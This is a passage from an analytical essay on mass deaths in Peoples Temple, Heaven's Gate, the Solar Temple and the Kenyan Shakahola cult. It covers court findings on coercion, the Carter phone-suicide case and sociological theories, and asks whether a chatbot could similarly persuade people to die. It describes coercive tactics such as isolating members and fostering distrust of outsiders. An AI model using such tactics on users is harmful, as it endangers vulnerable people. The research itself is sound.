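Jones is polite to Miller. He says he likes her and that she has always been a good agitator, and he agrees to have someone contact the Soviets. The crowd is much harsher. One woman demands to know why Miller doesn't leave, and a man tells her she is alive only because of Jones. Miller complains that people become hostile when anyone has a different idea.

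Much of the anger at Miller starts when she claims a right to decide for herself. Nine months earlier, going to another country had been one of several proposals. By November, many of her listeners had publicly promised to die, and agreeing with her would have meant taking that back in front of the same neighbours. Miller therefore had to argue against their promises as well as against Jones, which allowed him to sound patient.

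One other person on the tape, Don Sly, looks for a way out. He had attacked Ryan with a knife that afternoon, and he offers to go if it would help. Jones refuses, and the crowd backs Jones. The recording has many breaks, some in the middle of Miller's exchanges with Jones, so other objections may be missing. Stanley Clayton, who escaped that day, at first reported that one person resisted and later said several had.

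### Who stayed in Heaven's Gate

Bonnie Nettles and Marshall Applewhite let doubters go, and sometimes sent them away. In April 1976 they gathered their followers at a campground in Wyoming and turned a loose movement into what they called the Class. Lalich estimates that half or more of the group left early on, soon after the rules tightened. Students took new names, at first from the Bible and later invented ones ending in "-ody", which marked them as children of the Next Level. They had to report to a central post every twelve minutes in case the leaders needed anything. When they were away from the group, they were supposed to stop and report in their minds.

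Other rules fixed the width of a pancake and the amount of toothpaste on a brush. Under rules like these, students constantly asked what an "Older Member" would want and rarely practiced making their own decisions. They discussed their lapses at "slippage meetings". Early on, the leaders also asked people how far they would go for the cause and had them write notes describing their commitment.

The departures made the group more committed even if nobody who stayed changed their mind. Suppose 100 people join, of whom 40 are sure and 60 have doubts. If 50 of the doubters leave, the share of firm believers doubles from 40% to 80%, and each remaining doubter has nine fellow doubters to talk to instead of 59. The leaders can then introduce a stricter rule with less resistance, and if that rule drives out a few more doubters, the next one will be even easier to introduce. Lalich describes the same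 process in Heaven's Gate, where control became more effective as resistance dwindled.

At Jonestown, the Temple's legal adviser, Eugene Chaikin, similarly suggested letting dissidents go home, which he thought would leave fewer troublemakers and more food. Carolyn Layton, one of Jones's closest aides, disagreed because she feared discipline would collapse. So Jonestown kept its doubters and had to watch them. Heaven's Gate lost most of its doubters in the first year, so it could rely much more on its students to police themselves.

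By 1997 some students had been waiting for over twenty years. They had no careers to return to, and some had hardly seen their families. Lalich suggests that the fear of being left behind may have outweighed the fear that Applewhite was wrong. In a farewell statement, one student wrote that nothing would be left on Earth once he had gone. Lalich uses the term "bounded choice" for decisions made inside a closed belief system after life outside it has become unimaginable. The term fits that student well, but it is a weaker fit for the people who left after many years and the follower who had been in and out of the group since 1976, since they could evidently still imagine living somewhere else.

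People may stay in a group because they have invested years in it, but this motive is hard to separate from belief. Someone who stays for twenty years may feel trapped by what they would lose by leaving, or may still think the teaching is true. Researchers can separate these causes in experiments where small requests lead to larger ones, but only with far lower stakes.

### The Solar Temple's inner circle

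The people closest to Joseph Di Mambro had also given a lot of time and money to his group. At least twelve of the 53 who died in October 1994 had belonged to his circle since 1977 or earlier, and the most committed members had pooled their salaries. The order had 442 members in January 1989, but it began to shrink when fifteen people left after Di Mambro's son exposed the fake apparitions. More resigned in 1993 when they saw that their donations were paying for improvements to their leader's house.

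According to Mayer, the most dedicated members gradually cut their ties with the outside world. Di Mambro told them to be on call 24 hours a day and to move quickly once the order came. The messages they received in the winter of 1993–94 urged them to stop looking for anyone to save and to feel no remorse about leaving. Someone who might have to go at any hour cannot easily make plans with friends and has no natural moment to ask for advice. Being on call also helps explain why some victims dropped everything so suddenly when the summons came.

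The inner circle remained in contact with ordinary members, however. The leaders saw other people regularly that summer while preparing the successor organisation launched at Avignon. Di Mambro's wife, Jocelyne, knew about the plan and still prepared monthly instructions for members that ran to May 1995. But the leaders kept the plan from most of the people they saw, who therefore could not object to it.

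Meanwhile the leaders' distrust grew. Quebec police had tapped members' telephones in 1993 while investigating illegal guns. In August 1994 a lawyer handling Jocelyne Di Mambro's passport application warned her about a French criminal inquiry, and five days later someone in the group wrote a letter accusing the French interior minister of trying to destroy the order. Another text from that period describes listening devices in every car and calls the group's police file the most important of the decade. Mayer found no sign that anyone was watching them by then, and the French inquiry concerned unexplained bank transfers. The lawyer's warning might have frightened the leaders into stopping, but they took the imagined surveillance as evidence that their mission had cosmic importance, and so as another reason to go ahead with the deaths.

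Mayer thinks the defections hurt Di Mambro more than any outside opponent did. They left fewer doubters in the group, as in Heaven's Gate, but Di Mambro could not bear losing members.

### Four kinds of isolation

Physical isolation, through distance or confinement, mattered greatly at Jonestown and very little elsewhere. Heaven's Gate members spent their last years in a rented house and worked as web designers, and many Solar Temple members lived near Geneva. Evidently, a group suicide can happen even when the group lives near other people.

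Social isolation means having nobody to confide in. Heaven's Gate isolated its students by separating them from their families and discouraging private attachments. At Jonestown, people were isolated even in crowded cabins, because a neighbour or a son might report what they said.

Informational isolation is a lack of facts from outside the group. Jones read the news to the community himself, often from Soviet sources, and told residents that Ryan was a fascist, although the Temple's own fact sheet described him as a liberal with a largely liberal voting record. But outside information does not always correct what a leader says. In September 1978 Mark Lane, an American lawyer known for his theories about the Kennedy assassination, visited Jonestown and publicly declared that there was a "massive conspiracy" against the Temple. To residents, an educated outsider was confirming what Jones had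 been telling them for years.

People who distrust outsiders may hear the facts and still discount them. Corcoran's *Chocolate Pudding and Space Aliens* describes a 1996 recruitment tape in which Applewhite told viewers to think about his message on their own and not to ask friends or neighbours, who would only call it silly. A viewer who accepted this advice would take a friend's objection as proof that Applewhite had been right about friends. All three groups developed this kind of distrust, and it seems the hardest to undo because contact with outsiders can strengthen it.

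One trusted person could sometimes help a member try to leave. In the autumn of 1978 Monica Bagby told Vernon Gosney that they should get out of Jonestown. He first thought she was trying to trap him, but he decided to trust her. On the evening of 17 November he slipped a note to a visiting reporter saying that they both wanted to leave. Gunmen wounded them both at the airstrip the next day, but they survived.

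## Court and forensic evidence on coercion

Members of Peoples Temple carried out the airstrip attack that injured Gosney and Bagby, so persuasion alone can't explain what happened in Guyana. A chatbot has no guards, so the more of a group's deaths were forced, the less we can learn about chatbots from its history. The best evidence of force comes from pathologists and courts.

### Who could choose at Jonestown

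Of the 918 dead, 365 were under 20 and 211 were 60 or older. About 300 were infants and children, who could not consent. Catherine Wessinger, who studies violence in religious groups, thinks some of the elderly probably had no choice either, and neither did the dissidents whom the leaders had reportedly drugged and confined. The argument over whether the deaths were murder or suicide is therefore mainly about the able-bodied adults, who were perhaps half of the dead.

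Leslie Mootoo, the Guyanese government's pathologist, saw marks on the upper arms of at least seventy adults. He questioned whether they had died voluntarily, because the marks suggested that other people had killed them. According to Moore, several writers call the deaths murder based on his testimony. Seventy is roughly one in nine of the adults, so even if all seventy died by force, most of the deaths would remain unexplained. A mark also can't show whether a person had resisted, asked for help or was already dying. But seventy is a minimum, and embalming destroyed evidence that might have raised or lowered the count.

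Two of the planners expected people to resist. Moore quotes a note to Jones from her sister Annie, who wrote that she had never thought people would line up to be killed, and that a select group would have to kill most of them secretly. Moore's other sister, Carolyn Layton, asked in a planning paper how anyone would convince Jones's son Stephan. Both women knew the residents well, and they evidently did not take the public pledges as proof that people would comply. On the day, however, Jones announced the plan openly, and many people did line up.

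Moore thinks the adults died as martyrs, while Josef Dieckman thinks they had no real choice. Part of this dispute is about the word "suicide". The sociologist Émile Durkheim applied it to any death that results from the victim's own act, if the victim knows the act will be fatal. By that definition, an adult who took part under armed guard still died by suicide. Stern-Gillet ties suicide to responsibility and therefore considers "forced suicide" a contradiction.

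The two views are also more compatible than they look, because a resident could sincerely want to be a martyr and still have no way out. Wessinger points out that there is no evidence of anyone physically forcing able-bodied adults to join in, and that some people escaped. Her critics answer that the guards carried rifles. Almost none of the members who were elsewhere that day killed themselves, which suggests that many residents would have left if the guards had put down their guns and a truck had been waiting.

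Jones also misled the people who were willing to die, which was itself a form of coercion. A parent who believed his warnings about torture was choosing between two deaths. By that evening the authorities were likely to respond in some way, because Temple gunmen had just killed a congressman, but nobody was coming to torture children.

Four of the deaths took place at the Temple's house in Georgetown, about 150 miles from the guards. Liane Harris, who had said on tape that she would rather be dead than lose Jonestown, died there with her mother, Sharon Amos, and two younger siblings. Because the siblings were children, at least two of the four deaths were killings. Amos had received Jones's instructions by radio. Other members in Georgetown and San Francisco learned of the same instructions and did not follow them. Amos was very committed, and an order from a distance was apparently enough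 for her to bring about the deaths of people close to her.

### The Solar Temple's killings

On 30 September 1994, Solar Temple members acting for Joseph Di Mambro killed Tony and Nicky Dutoit and their three-month-old son at a house in Quebec. They were the first people to die in the group's "transit", although the Dutoits had left the group and were not taking part. Tony had worked on the special effects behind the group's apparitions and had told other members about them. Nicky had become pregnant against Di Mambro's wishes, and he told followers that the baby was the Antichrist.

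The magistrate André Piller counted only fifteen of the group's 1994 deaths in Quebec and Switzerland as suicides in the full sense. The people he described as "helped" by others are the hardest to classify. Investigators found a sedative in many of the bodies at one of the two Swiss sites. Some of the dead may have asked for it, and others may have believed they were attending a ceremony. Someone who had agreed to a journey years earlier had not necessarily agreed to let a friend kill them that night.

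The later deaths also involved killing. Three of the sixteen people who died in France in 1995 were children, and investigators concluded that two of the adults had killed the others and then themselves. The five deaths in Quebec in March 1997 look the most voluntary. Three teenagers in the house persuaded their parents to let them live. The five adults went ahead although the founders had been dead for over two years and refusing was evidently possible, at least for the teenagers.

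### Kanungu

Newspapers around the world first reported the deaths at Kanungu, in south-western Uganda, as another Jonestown. In March 2000 several hundred members of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a breakaway Catholic group, died together in a building there. Police then found hundreds more bodies buried at other properties the group had used. Many of these people had died weeks or months earlier, and some of the bodies showed signs of violence. Investigators also reported that someone had nailed the Kanungu building shut. allAfrica's *Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026), a report on the Kenyan case, puts the Ugandan toll at more than 700.

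The leaders had predicted that the world would end at the end of 1999. When it did not, members who had sold their belongings reportedly began asking for their money back, which would have given the leaders a motive for murder. It remains unclear whether the leaders died or fled, and the authorities reburied most of the bodies without identifying them. The people who gathered that morning may well have expected to go to heaven, but that does not mean they consented to be killed. The sealed building and earlier graves make Kanungu a poor example of group suicide.

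### What the Kenyan courts decided

The courts could hear from survivors of Shakahola, where police rescued 67 adults and 25 children, according to People Daily's *Malindi Court places Pastor Mackenzie and 30 others on defence* (2026). In the prosecution's account, which the article summarises, Paul Mackenzie moved his ministry to the forest in 2019 and attracted followers with promises of farmland and a shared settlement. They gave up their property, destroyed their identity documents, left their jobs and broke off contact with relatives, so some families might have had no home to return to by the time they heard the final teaching. Witnesses described some of the accused as village elders, guards, cooks and grave diggers.

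Prosecutors split the case by type of victim and offence, which produced four verdicts in six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Victims | Offence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | 190 children and one adult | Murder | The High Court convicted all 29 accused |
| 25 November | Children at the settlement | Cruelty and assault | A children's court convicted Mackenzie on six counts and acquitted him on others |
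| 26 November | Followers in general | Radicalisation, organised crime and terrorism offences | A magistrate convicted Mackenzie on all five counts |
| 27 November | 123 adults | Manslaughter | A magistrate convicted Mackenzie and 29 others and acquitted 60 |

The murder charges show how little the forensic work could establish. Kenya Law's *Republic v Mackenzie & 30 others* (2025), a pre-trial appeal ruling, records that prosecutors could identify only 11 of the 191 victims. The charges list the other 180 as unknown boys, unknown girls and children whose sex nobody could determine. No count gave an exact date. The defence objected that nobody could prepare an alibi for a period of nearly three years, and one judge told the prosecutors to cut the case to twelve counts. The prosecutors appealed, and the trial went ahead on all 191 counts.

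The accused argued that the children had taken part voluntarily. Justice Diana Kavedza rejected this because all but one of the victims were under 16, as allAfrica's *Court Convicts All 29 Shakahola Accused of Murder* (2026) reports. Once a court decides that a child cannot consent to die, the parents' religious purpose is no defence. On 6 November Kavedza sentenced Mackenzie to two consecutive terms of 100 years. allAfrica's *Paul Mackenzie Sentenced to 200 Years in Prison Over Shakahola Deaths* (2026) says that one term was for the child victims and the other for adults, but The National's *Kenyan death cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison* (2026) says that the terms were divided by how the victims died. The second account seems more likely, since only one victim was an adult.

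Prosecutors brought the lesser charge of manslaughter for the adults' deaths, with 238 counts against 95 people (The Star, 2024). The charges described the deaths as killings in a suicide pact, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Shakahola trial*. In English law, a person who kills someone under such a pact is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder if they can show that the pact existed and that they had a settled intention of dying too (Poole, 2025). Kenya's penal code has a similar rule.

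The manslaughter verdict is therefore compatible with the adults having agreed to die, but it does not establish that they agreed freely. The prosecution's account makes the pact look very unequal. *Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper New Statesman, reports the prosecution's claim that the children were to die first, then the women, then the men, with Mackenzie last. That order would let a leader promise to share the sacrifice without having to prove he meant it, and Mackenzie was still alive when the police came.

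The magistrate, Alex Ithuku, found Mackenzie guilty of manslaughter, saying that Mackenzie had ordered the deaths, set the sequence in which people were to die, directed followers to secluded places and taken part in what came afterwards. Once children had died, the sequence would have put great pressure on their parents, although the magistrate did not explicitly say this in the verdict. A mother who came to doubt the teaching would have had to accept that her child had died for nothing. Moore notes the same effect at Jonestown, where killing the children first made the parents' deaths "virtually assured".

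Kavedza also found that adults used violence against children who resisted or tried to escape, and that eight of the children died from direct violence. The other 183 murder victims died under the regime Mackenzie had ordered, and the children among them depended on adults for everything. Several of the convicted had put their own children through it. Mackenzie says he forced nobody, and for many of these deaths he may not have needed to use force himself, because his followers used it for him. Prosecutors relied on a section of the penal code that makes a person who counsels or procures a crime as guilty as the person who carries it out.

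Some of the convicted still believed what he had taught them. In pre-sentence interviews, after more than three years, most still expressed the beliefs behind the killings. Kavedza gave as one reason for refusing the death penalty that some saw death as the way to heaven and to their dead children. Followers had allegedly called the burials weddings. People awaiting sentence usually have good reason to sound repentant, so what they said in the interviews is better evidence of sincere belief than anything they said in the forest. However, the interviews covered only survivors, so they don't show what the dead believed.

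The defence lawyer Lawrence Obonyo asked why one person should answer for "the individual choices of others". That is a fair question about the adults, but it has much less force for the children. The 60 acquittals suggest that the magistrate did not hold everyone at the settlement equally responsible. The human rights defender Redempta Mwikali objected that some of those acquitted had caused their own children's deaths, and that the court had not believed the young survivors. Inquisitr's *Kenyan court convicts Paul Mackenzie of manslaughter in 123 deaths* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed local report that the magistrate cleared Mackenzie over the remaining 115 deaths, a figure that matches the difference between 238 and 123.

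Appeals in the murder case are under way, the Director of Public Prosecutions intends to challenge the 60 acquittals, and one of Mackenzie's lawyers has said he will appeal against the manslaughter conviction after sentencing.

In the radicalisation case, the offence was promoting an extreme belief system, so a person could be guilty through teaching alone. allAfrica's *Mackenzie, Spouse, Second-in-Command Convicted On All Five Counts* (2026) reports that the magistrate convicted Mackenzie, his wife and seven others of this offence and acquitted 22 people. But the convictions don't establish how many people would have died if there had been teaching but no guards.

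### The deaths of 2025

Mackenzie was already in a maximum-security prison when more of his former followers died. In 2025 investigators found bodies at Kwa Binzaro, less than 30 kilometres from Shakahola, and prosecutors have since charged him and others over 52 deaths. They allege that he phoned former followers, addressed their meetings remotely and told them to travel to the coast and die there. If this is true, it is the closest parallel in the Kenyan cases to what a chatbot could do, because he could reach these people only through a phone or a screen.

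The evidence against Mackenzie includes call records, mobile payments and the testimony of accomplices, according to Nation.Africa's *How Mackenzie led new 'suicide pact' from prison cell*. Investigators also recovered handwritten notes from his cells that allegedly list phone transactions, CTV News (2026) reports in *Preacher to be charged over 52 more deaths*. In July 2026 a protected witness told a court that Mackenzie had instructed her by phone from prison. She also said that a co-accused, Shallyne Temba, had already persuaded her family to leave home and move to the site, according to Kamau (2026) in *Protected Witness Tells Court*.

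The prosecution's own case makes Mackenzie's influence from a distance less impressive. It alleges that Temba and others toured several counties to find former members, arranged land and transport, and held people at the homestead under guard. The people Mackenzie phoned had known his teaching for years. On this account, he provided the authority while his associates isolated people and used force. His calls quite possibly would have achieved very little without Temba.

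Prosecutors again separated the victims by age. They charged 29 deaths as manslaughter under a suicide pact. For 23 children, they charged murder as a crime against humanity, with ordinary murder as the alternative. All the accused deny it, according to Nation.Africa's *Prosecution slaps Mackenzie, Temba with crimes against humanity charges* (2026), and Mackenzie's direction of these deaths is still an allegation. allAfrica's *Witness Tells Court How Father's Faith Led Him to Quit Prison Job* (2026) describes testimony in the manslaughter trial from a man whose father quit the prison service out of devotion to Mackenzie before the family disappeared. In September, prosecution witnesses were still testifying in a third case, on radicalisation, according to allAfrica's *Kwa Binzaro Trial* (2026).

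### Michelle Carter and a phone call

An American court held Michelle Carter responsible for the death of Conrad Roy, whom she had influenced entirely by message and phone. Roy was 18 when he died in Massachusetts in July 2014, and Carter was 17. They lived in different towns and had met only a few times, but they wrote to each other constantly and Carter thought of him as her boyfriend. Roy suffered from depression and had attempted suicide before. Carter had earlier urged him to get treatment, but in the weeks before his death she began pressing him to kill himself.

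Judge Lawrence Moniz convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for telling Roy by phone to continue after he had stopped his suicide attempt, and for then failing to call for help. Roy had begun the attempt on a plan of his own, and Moniz held that by stopping he broke the chain of events he had started. Moniz did not find that Carter's messages had caused Roy's death.

The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, upheld Carter's conviction in 2019. It had ruled in 2016 that the case could go ahead even though she was miles away from Roy and had used only words. The court reasoned that pressure from a trusted person could overwhelm a depressed 18-year-old's remaining willpower. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Carter's appeal.

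Critics of the ruling point out that nobody recorded the call, and that the main evidence for what Carter said is a message she sent to a friend about two months later, in which she might have exaggerated her part. Many lawyers also think that a person who carries out the final act is its cause, whatever someone else has told them to do. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts argued that punishing speech in this way could make people afraid to talk honestly with a dying relative. The court answered that comforting or supporting an adult who has decided to end their life was a different matter. Minnesota's Supreme Court had been more protective of speech in 2014, when it struck down a state ban on encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it.

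The argument that a call could matter seems stronger than the evidence about this one. Roy had stopped, he was frightened, and the person he most relied on was on the line, so a different answer could plausibly have saved him that night. But a criminal court can't test what would have happened without the call, and given his history, Roy might have died another day. Lawsuits against AI companies now face the same difficulty in proving cause.

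### What persuasion did without guards

Persuasion has almost certainly contributed to deaths even where there were no guards. Thirty-nine people died in Heaven's Gate with no sign that anyone forced them, and the adults in Quebec in 1997 could apparently have left with the teenagers. The Carter ruling concerned one vulnerable person and one other person speaking to them by phone. In each case, though, those who died already had a strong reason to listen, either twenty years of shared belief or a long depression and very few people to confide in. None of these cases shows that a stranger could talk a contented person with ordinary friendships into suicide.

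The evidence is also skewed, because trials start from a death and people who hear such words and do nothing rarely appear in court files. We therefore cannot use it to estimate how often such words fail. Jones's instructions reached members in two cities, and nearly all of them ignored him. The Quebec teenagers had grown up around the doctrine and still refused.

Words can also lead one person to use force on another. Mackenzie's followers guarded the settlement and beat its children, and Sharon Amos killed two of her children in Georgetown with no guards present. A chatbot cannot physically restrain anyone, but a user who had come to hold a false belief through conversations with one could, and the victim might be a child who had never used it.

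## How sociologists explain the deaths, and how rare they are

Sociologists disagree about why people died even in the cases where nobody seems to have used force, partly because there are two things to explain. John Hall, who wrote one of the fullest histories of Peoples Temple, distinguished the movement from the event, because the reasons people joined and stayed may not explain why they died on a particular day. Robbins, in *The Second Wave of Jonestown Literature*, considers this attention to the event the strength of Hall's approach. The distinction is also a good way to test the main explanations, since some of them explain one much better than the other.

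### Control from within

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", a programme of confession and re-education that China's Communist government ran in prisons and universities. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) he described eight features of such places. The people in charge control what others hear, stage events that look spontaneous, demand purity and require confession. They also treat their doctrine as beyond question, replace argument with stock phrases, put doctrine above personal experience and decide who deserves to exist.

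Jonestown had most of these features. But Lifton's prisoners could not leave, while Heaven's Gate students could, and few of the Westerners he met stayed convinced for long after leaving China.

Lalich's theory of bounded choice is an attempt to explain people who stay with the door open. She borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people choose sensibly among the options they can see, with limited time and information. In a closed group, the leader and the other members largely determine which options a person can see. Lalich identifies four elements:

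- Charismatic authority is the emotional bond between leader and followers, which makes the leader's decisions seem legitimate.
- A transcendent belief system offers a total explanation of past, present and future, with an exact recipe for the personal change that salvation requires.
- Systems of control are the visible rules, ranks and procedures.
- Systems of influence are the pressures that members put on one another through example, shared habits and watching each other.

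Together these form what she calls a self-sealing system, which is closed to contrary evidence because members can read almost anything as confirmation. Heaven's Gate taught its members that people destined for the group carried a "deposit" of knowledge from the Next Level, and later that they had never been human. A member who had always felt out of place could take that feeling as proof. The group saw feeling at home on Earth as a human weakness to overcome, so that feeling couldn't count against the teaching either. Over time a member may develop what Lifton called personal closure, and refuse to consider other ideas even when nobody is watching.

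Lalich's theory convincingly describes how someone could stay for twenty years, but it is less convincing as a claim about free will. Lalich concludes that truly devoted members have no choices except those the group gives them, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that. If a student leaves after ten years, a defender of the theory can always say that the student was never truly devoted.

Lalich developed the theory of bounded choice by comparing Heaven's Gate with the Democratic Workers Party, a left-wing organisation in California she had once belonged to. The party's members expelled their leader and disbanded in the 1980s without a group suicide. Bounded choice may well explain why people stayed in both groups, but it can't by itself explain why only Heaven's Gate ended in group suicide.

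### The dispute over brainwashing

After Jonestown, many people preferred a simpler account in which the followers had been helpless. In a chapter of Moore and McGehee's *New Religious Movements, Mass Suicide, and Peoples Temple* (1989), Judith Weightman argues that campaigners against cults already talked about brainwashing and mind control, and that a horrified public took up these ideas with relief. Some parents acted on them by paying "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs.

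Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the idea on the Unification Church, a movement from Korea whose members newspapers called "Moonies". In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) explains that she insisted on independent funding and on a complete list of British members from which she could pick interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a database of statistics on British religion, lists her survey samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

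Barker tracked more than a thousand people who signed up for the movement's residential workshops in and around London in 1979. Ninety per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential converts got very similar results at around the same time.

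The percentages in the review imply that about 60% of joiners leave in under two years. Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, cites Barker among others for a figure of more than 90%. Most joiners leave by either figure, but the review's percentages suggest that the movement keeps considerably more of them.

Critics of Barker's conclusion reply that 4% is a lot for a short course that asks people to give up their careers. This seems right to me, though the people the course persuaded had all volunteered to attend, and some were probably half-persuaded already.

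The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki made a different objection. He used "brainwashing" to mean a process that makes leaving feel unbearable to people who are already committed, so the number of strangers who join after a workshop is weak evidence of whether it happens.

Each camp has accused the other of bias. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that the idea of brainwashing suits almost everyone except the new religions, because it relieves the other parties of responsibility for a person's decision to join. Barker's opponents called her an apologist and said the movement was using her. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, think political and ideological values have shaped the whole argument, since sociologists share no basic theory that could settle it. They may be right, but claims and figures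 can be accurate even when they suit the people who present them.

Much of the disagreement about brainwashing comes from the word's two meanings. One is a technique that nobody can resist or recover from, and Barker's figures are strong evidence against it. The other is intense social pressure that makes leaving very hard, and few people deny that this happens. Dawson, who rejects the term, says that new religions use much the same methods of influence as armies and therapists. That is only partly reassuring, because it means that people can gain a great deal of influence over someone without a secret technique.

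### Conflict with outsiders

Hall argued that the deaths at Jonestown resulted from a struggle between the Temple and the Concerned Relatives. The relatives called Jonestown a concentration camp, and its leaders accused the relatives of conspiracy. Under pressure, the leaders tightened discipline and staged more of what visitors saw, which gave the relatives more to complain about. Hall thought the deaths would have been much less likely without the confrontation caused by Congressman Ryan's visit.

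He also explained why other hostile sects survive. Most groups that condemn the world end up living quietly alongside it. Jones never settled whether Jonestown was a refuge from the coming catastrophe or one side in a war. Talking about a relentless enemy helped him keep order, but it made a quiet life in the jungle harder to believe in.

This explains the timing at Jonestown far better than bounded choice does. The Solar Temple is harder to explain this way, since it faced opposition that Mayer describes as "very modest". A French anti-cult organisation gave Luc Jouret two lines in a booklet in 1984 and left him out of the 1987 edition. Quebec police opened their gun investigation in February 1993, the month of the first known text on the "departure", so the investigation could have prompted the idea. Mayer thinks the idea came first, because the group's attempt to buy guns suggests that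 its leaders were already considering it.

Mayer thinks Joseph Di Mambro's anger at dissenters inside the group mattered more, although most of them had never complained in public. On 3 October 1994, when some of the victims were probably already dead, Di Mambro or an assistant was drafting letters that accused two former members of blackmail.

Supporters of the conflict account can reply that people react to the threats they perceive. *Violence and new religions* (Cimino, 2002) reports a similar view from the sociologist David Bromley, who thinks violence is hard to predict from objective measures because it depends on whether a group feels under assault. The theory would then cover the Solar Temple, whose leaders imagined listening devices in every car. But it would also be much harder to test, because many groups feel persecuted.

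Even the broader version does not easily explain Heaven's Gate, whose members faced little worse than mockery. In *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, Walliss concludes that outside opposition is neither necessary nor sufficient, though he accepts that it explains the deaths of more than seventy Branch Davidians at Waco, Texas, in 1993, after a 51-day standoff with the US authorities.

### Reasons that made sense to members

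David Chidester's history of Peoples Temple and Benjamin Zeller's history of Heaven's Gate take the members' beliefs seriously and start from how members saw the world. Chidester thought most early explanations of Jonestown let people distance themselves from the dead. Calling the dead mad or brainwashed meant nobody had to consider whether ordinary people could have made the same decision.

In Chidester's account, Jones taught that America classed Black people, women and the poor as less than human and would eventually destroy many of them. To someone who believed this, choosing their own death could seem more human than dying in a nuclear war or a racial massacre. Zeller similarly sees the members of Heaven's Gate as religious people whose decision followed from their beliefs. His view is consistent with Balch and Taylor's observation that members prepared carefully and seemed excited in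 their farewell videos.

Robbins admires Chidester's book but objects that it treats the Temple's worldview as fixed and shared by everyone. Weightman had described almost two movements in one, with an idealistic, mostly white leadership and a largely Black membership who cared more about healing. If she was right, we may learn a good deal about Jones's aides from his theology, but much less about members who joined for healing. Robbins also wanted more on how the conflict led up to the final day. Beliefs held for years can't by themselves explain why people act on them in a particular week.

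The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave a more general account in *Suicide* (1897). He linked what he called egoistic suicide to weak ties with other people. Altruistic suicide happens when people are so absorbed in a group that their own lives matter little beside its purposes, as when followers die because their chief has died. Heaven's Gate closely fits the altruistic type. One student, Glnody, described leaving with Applewhite as a chance to show loyalty and love.

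The religious-studies scholar George Chryssides has applied modern suicide research to Heaven's Gate. Clinicians usually ask about depression, hopelessness and recent losses. The students' cheerful farewells don't fit this profile well, but some leaders of such groups fit it better. Quebec police who tapped the telephone of Jouret, of the Solar Temple, in 1993 heard him complain constantly of tiredness and say he was eager to leave the world. It is quite possible that a leader was suicidal in the ordinary clinical sense while the followers died mainly out of loyalty, in which case no single type of suicide would cover everyone in the group.

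### A leader in trouble

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, treated charisma as a relationship. A leader has it only while followers believe in it, and so has to keep proving it. Weber wrote that in ancient China a drought could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate. Dawson lists four problems that charismatic leaders therefore face: maintaining their image, limiting how strongly followers identify with them, passing some authority to rules and officials, and continuing to produce successes. He thinks leaders who handle these problems badly can push a group towards extremes.

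Walliss looks for three kinds of crisis in the main cases: lost reputation, exposed trickery and failing health. The leaders had health problems in nearly all of them, although some were partly imaginary. Jones said he had cancer, but his autopsy contradicted his claims of serious illness. Applewhite believed he was dying of cancer, but his autopsy found none, though his heart disease was real. Di Mambro had diabetes and had been diagnosed with cancer.

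The clearest loss of reputation was that of Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo. He predicted that his party would win seats in the 1990 general election and that he would top the poll, but he got 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. He then announced that Aum would save only its own members, and the group secretly began to make weapons, which it used on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The same kind of humiliation can evidently lead a group to kill outsiders, so this theory predicts instability better than it predicts suicide.

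For the Solar Temple, Walliss emphasizes Jouret's conviction in 1993, after which escape from the Earth gradually replaced survival as the group's main theme. The dates don't fully support this, because talk of a "transit" had begun two or three years earlier. That is closer to the exposure of Di Mambro's faked apparitions around 1990, though the timing alone is weak evidence that the exposure caused the change.

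Walliss thinks such crises were enough on their own only in Heaven's Gate and at Kanungu in Uganda. The Ugandan leaders made prophecies for 1992, 1995 and 1999, and all three failed. One follower pushed a 96-page book of complaints under a leader's door. Witnesses said that when members complained, leaders summoned them to a meeting and nobody saw them again. This is good evidence that leaders in trouble may kill, but it does little to explain why anyone would die willingly.

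The theory does not easily explain the 21 later deaths in the Solar Temple, because by then neither founder had any authority left to lose. Such crises are also very common. Leaders explain away failed prophecies, recover from scandals or die of natural causes, and most of their groups continue or quietly break up.

### Why shared features predict so little

The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* counts more than 2,000 religious groups in the United States and fewer than two dozen groups involved in incidents with several deaths since the 1970s. Those incidents include other kinds of violence, so group suicides are rarer still. In the early 1970s, people warned that various new religions were about to turn violent, but most of those warnings were unfounded.

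Researchers who study only groups in which people died are selecting on the outcome. Suppose they examine five such groups and find that all five were isolated. They have learned that isolation is common where people die together, but not whether it makes such deaths more likely. To learn that, they also need to study groups where nobody died. Isolation would be almost useless as a warning sign if nine in ten peaceful groups were just as isolated, but it would matter a great deal if only one in fifty were.

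The comparison groups are hard to count because, according to Dawson, hundreds of new religions appear in North America every few years and only a small fraction last long enough for anyone to notice them. He names three internal conditions for violence: beliefs about the end of the world or at least a rejection of it, a strong attachment to a charismatic leader, and growing separation from society. He calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and says almost all new religions have some degree of each. He says the danger comes from having too much of them in certain combinations, but admits it is hard to say how much is too much.

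There are too few cases to say confidently that any condition is even necessary for a group suicide. Heaven's Gate shows that a serious outside enemy isn't, because the group had none. Even if a condition appears in every known case, the next case might lack it. Isolation and high commitment may be necessary, but they aren't sufficient, since many monasteries and communes have both and their members live to old age.

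### What each explanation needs

The explanations make different demands, which affects how far any of them could apply to a chatbot.

| Explanation | A group | A leader with motives | An enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
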